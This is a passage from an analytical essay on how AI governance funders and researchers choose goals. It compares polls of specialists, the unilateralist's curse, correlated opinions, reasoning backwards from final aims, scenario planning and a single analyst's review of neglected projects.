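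Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasons, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the project's estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate, and with four it rises to about one typical error.

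A simpler remedy is to hold a vote and respect the result. If the ten people in the example need a majority, the group errs only if at least six of them make the same mistake, and the probability of that is about 0.015 per cent.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten reviewers can block a good project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65 per cent chance that someone blocks it. Cotra would have made this mistake if she had cancelled the programmes because one respondent leaned negative.

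Who should vote is harder to settle. Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the project favours going ahead, because those who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone competent to judge, or everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open. Cotra polled people with relevant experience, few of whom could have launched a programme of this size.

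A rule of following the majority can also block good decisions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. Even so, a funder that supports only what most of its peers approve will miss some good ideas that are unpopular at first.

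Voting works this well only if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that all ten people have accepted the same bad argument for a harmful project. If they have, they will approve the project unanimously, so the risk of a wrong decision is at least 8 per cent instead of 0.015 per cent. Asking more people who have accepted the argument doesn't lower that risk.

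Cotra asked respondents how independent their views were, and 25 of the 30 gave themselves four or five out of five. Habryka gave himself a five but said he had learned a lot about the subject from Eliezer Yudkowsky and people close to MIRI. People can reach their own conclusions and still take many of their assumptions from the same few teachers. The poll was therefore a good check on whether Cotra had made a mistake her peers could see, but a much weaker check on beliefs most of them share, such as the belief that companies and governments would act on better measurements.

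### Finding goals without a survey

Some critics think a poll is the wrong way to find good goals. In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, johnswentworth (2023), who works on alignment rather than governance, listed the projects he would start with. When a commenter asked about research on broader strategy, including which intermediate goals are worth aiming for, he replied that such research could be very valuable but that a survey was not the way to do it.

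He would start from the final aim, such as avoiding death from AI, and reason backwards to what would have to happen first. He would get people to criticize the ideas, work out the main obstacles, and gather information on the options. This is meant to find goals and obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, which respondents can't rate.

In his post, for example, he expected that if a safety test raised an alarm, the company would hold some meetings, retrain the model until the alarm stopped, and release it anyway under pressure from executives. On this view, better tests alone won't help, because the obstacle is that nothing inside the company can stop a profitable release. He proposed lawsuits over harm that AI already causes, such as harm from deepfakes, to force companies to build procedures that can stop a release. A survey respondent might rate safety tests highly without having considered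 this obstacle.

Other readers objected to the liability proposal. One compared it to holding Adobe liable when children use Photoshop to forge driving licences. Another, in the comments on *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, described a broader pattern in which people choose an outcome and then suggest a policy that won't produce it and will predictably do damage. johnswentworth defended liability, arguing that a company whose product does more good than harm can afford to pay for the harm.

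The exchange shows why reasoning backwards from a final aim needs critics. One person can build a plausible argument that leads from the aim to a lawsuit, and may not notice its weakest step. A poll with room for comments is an easy way to find critics, as Habryka's warning about large training runs showed. But the comments are then the useful part, and a few well-chosen readers could also have supplied them.

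johnswentworth also doubted that choosing between broad goals, such as licensing and a moratorium, was what held the field back. He expected the hard part to be writing a law that would actually change what regulators and companies do. In 2021 Muehlhauser had thought nearly the opposite, that the lack of clarity about goals was one of the main bottlenecks. If johnswentworth is right, even a perfect poll on goals would make little difference.

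He did see one use for surveys, which is to create common knowledge. A belief is common knowledge in a group if everyone holds it, everyone knows that the others hold it, and so on. He argues in his post that what policymakers think the public believes matters at least as much as what the public actually believes, so a survey showing that voters fear human-level AI is valuable even if the result surprises nobody.

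Polls of specialists can serve the same purpose. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that AI companies pause work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, notes that little research on such tests had been published. To show that specialists take the subject seriously, it cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that companies should run these tests. An official who sees that figure can argue for testing without worrying about being alone.

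The survey of 53 goals was poorly suited to this because, under its sharing policy, a reader could find out what the respondents thought but not who else had read the survey. But Rethink Priorities had also wanted to widen the range of options people consider, and the survey's use in training programmes suggests it had some success.

This is a fair but partial answer to johnswentworth, since a newcomer who can think of ten goals will learn something from a list of 53. But most of that benefit comes from the list itself, which Rethink Priorities could have published without asking anyone to rate the goals. The ratings add something only if they are some guide to which goals are good, or if newcomers benefit from knowing what others in the field favour.

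BlueDot's current unit on plans for AI governance teaches students to question the reasoning behind a plan before they learn how popular it is. The unit doesn't assign the survey. Its readings include the nine strategic visions and an analysis by the think tank CSET of what five American policy proposals assume about who decides, who takes part and whether the mechanism would work.

### How far to defer

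Moss and Sleegers report that, before the 2024 leaders' survey began, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund warned its organisers that readers might defer too much to the results without asking whether they applied to their own situation. The fund raised this risk when it recommended a grant for the project.

Respondents rated which skills the whole movement most needed to recruit for over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training averaged 3.0. But an institute that studies whether AI systems can suffer may still need a philosopher more than another manager, in which case hiring the manager because of the survey would be a mistake.

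Deference also makes later polls less informative. If people read one year's average and move their own opinions towards it, the next poll will show more agreement although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that *n* related ones are worth when averaged:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. With 30 respondents and a correlation of 0.3, the result is

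30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1.

A thousand respondents with the same correlation would provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent respondents. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI governance specialists, but many of them read the same forums, attend the same events and depend on the same funders.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) question whether pollsters should treat researchers as authorities on the future. They criticise a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for presenting its respondents as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" and asking them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, such questions hide how uncertain researchers are and leave no room for people who think about the risks in other terms.

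The 2023 survey also cautions that its experts were not accurate forecasters, because their answers differed so much that few could be close to the truth, and because the wording of a question could change the answers considerably.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues see as a corrective to the attention AI safety gives to long-term dangers.

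The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. Answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears also went into separate categories. Adding these brings the total to 12 per cent, if no answer fell into more than one category. The final dataset has 4,260 responses, from about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people invited. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent includes people who started the survey without finishing it. The responses also date from the summer of 2024, when AI agents were much weaker.

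The point about privileged knowledge is stronger than the 3 per cent figure, and it applies to governance specialists too. They know things outsiders don't, such as which proposals a ministry would take seriously or how few people work on a problem, and a funder has good reason to trust them on those subjects. But nobody has lived through a transition to transformative AI, so specialists have no track record of judging whether a faster or slower one would be safer, and averaging their guesses doesn't make up for that.

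### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning avoids some of this dependence on forecasts by testing strategies against several possible futures, without first deciding which is most likely. Convergence Analysis recommends it because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have predicted AI reliably. In one forecasting tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, exchanged millions of words over several months, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

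The drawback is the number of scenarios. When Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work as AI develops, their five variables produced 486 combinations, so they examined the variables one at a time. Doing this makes the work feasible but can miss how the variables interact. For example, a planner might prefer AGI to arrive late if making it safe is hard, but early if making it safe is easy.

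Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which gave 15,116,544 possible scenarios. They surveyed experts on each variable and used a computer to reduce the answers to four scenarios that captured the main clusters. These four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts, so the method still relies on forecasting, which scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

Polling and scenario planning could work better together if the planning came first. Suppose that a programme on verifying international agreements would do 6 units of good if China turns out to be willing to negotiate, and 2 units of harm if it doesn't, because it would take talented people away from other work. With a probability *p* that China is willing, the programme is worth funding if

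6p − 2(1 − p) > 0,

which means that *p* has to be above 25 per cent. A pollster could then ask specialists on China whether the probability is above or below that figure. Two respondents who answer 30 and 90 per cent disagree widely about China but should both support the programme. A survey that asked only how they felt about funding it would have to rely on each of them to do this calculation alone.

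### One analyst's review

Another alternative is to pay someone to study the field and make recommendations. In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects across AI safety and governance. He spent three months on it and narrowed the task to two areas, advocacy about existential risk and making transformative AI go well for animals. He recommended four projects:

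- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI
- writing legislation to reduce it
- persuading developers to train models to take animals' interests into account
- developing and evaluating plans for animal welfare after transformative AI arrives.

A reader can follow his reasoning and reject a particular step, which isn't possible with an average rating. He favours advocacy over policy research partly because of an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. He also argues that research takes a long time to have an effect and that powerful AI may arrive soon. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 can accept the estimate and still prefer research.

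Readers can inspect his case for animals just as easily. He gives a 20 per cent chance, as an illustration, that AI which serves human values will still turn out badly for animals, and says that work on this problem receives much less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety. If extra money does more good in areas with less funding, the animal work may be the better investment. The argument depends on the two problems being about equally important and equally easy to make progress on, so a reader who thinks extinction is ten times worse will reach a different conclusion.

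The weakness of a review like this is that it depends so much on one person. Dickens had no background in policy and warned that he probably didn't know about important things happening there. He spent an hour on some topics that could each have filled a doctoral thesis. He also took several premises for granted, including the principles of effective altruism and the possibility that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. He chose to make strong recommendations that depend on his own assumptions because ones that everyone could accept would have been weak.

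Two of his four projects match advocacy and policy, which were among the sub-fields that attendees of the 2026 summit most often chose for extra resources. The agreement is mildly reassuring because his list came from argument rather than a vote. But he and the attendees come from overlapping communities and have probably heard many of the same arguments.

Dickens's main worry about advocacy was that some people he respects believe it backfires by default, and he didn't understand why. He made his recommendation anyway. He could have used a short poll to find out how many experienced policy staff share that belief, and asking for examples of advocacy that had backfired would have given him something to check.
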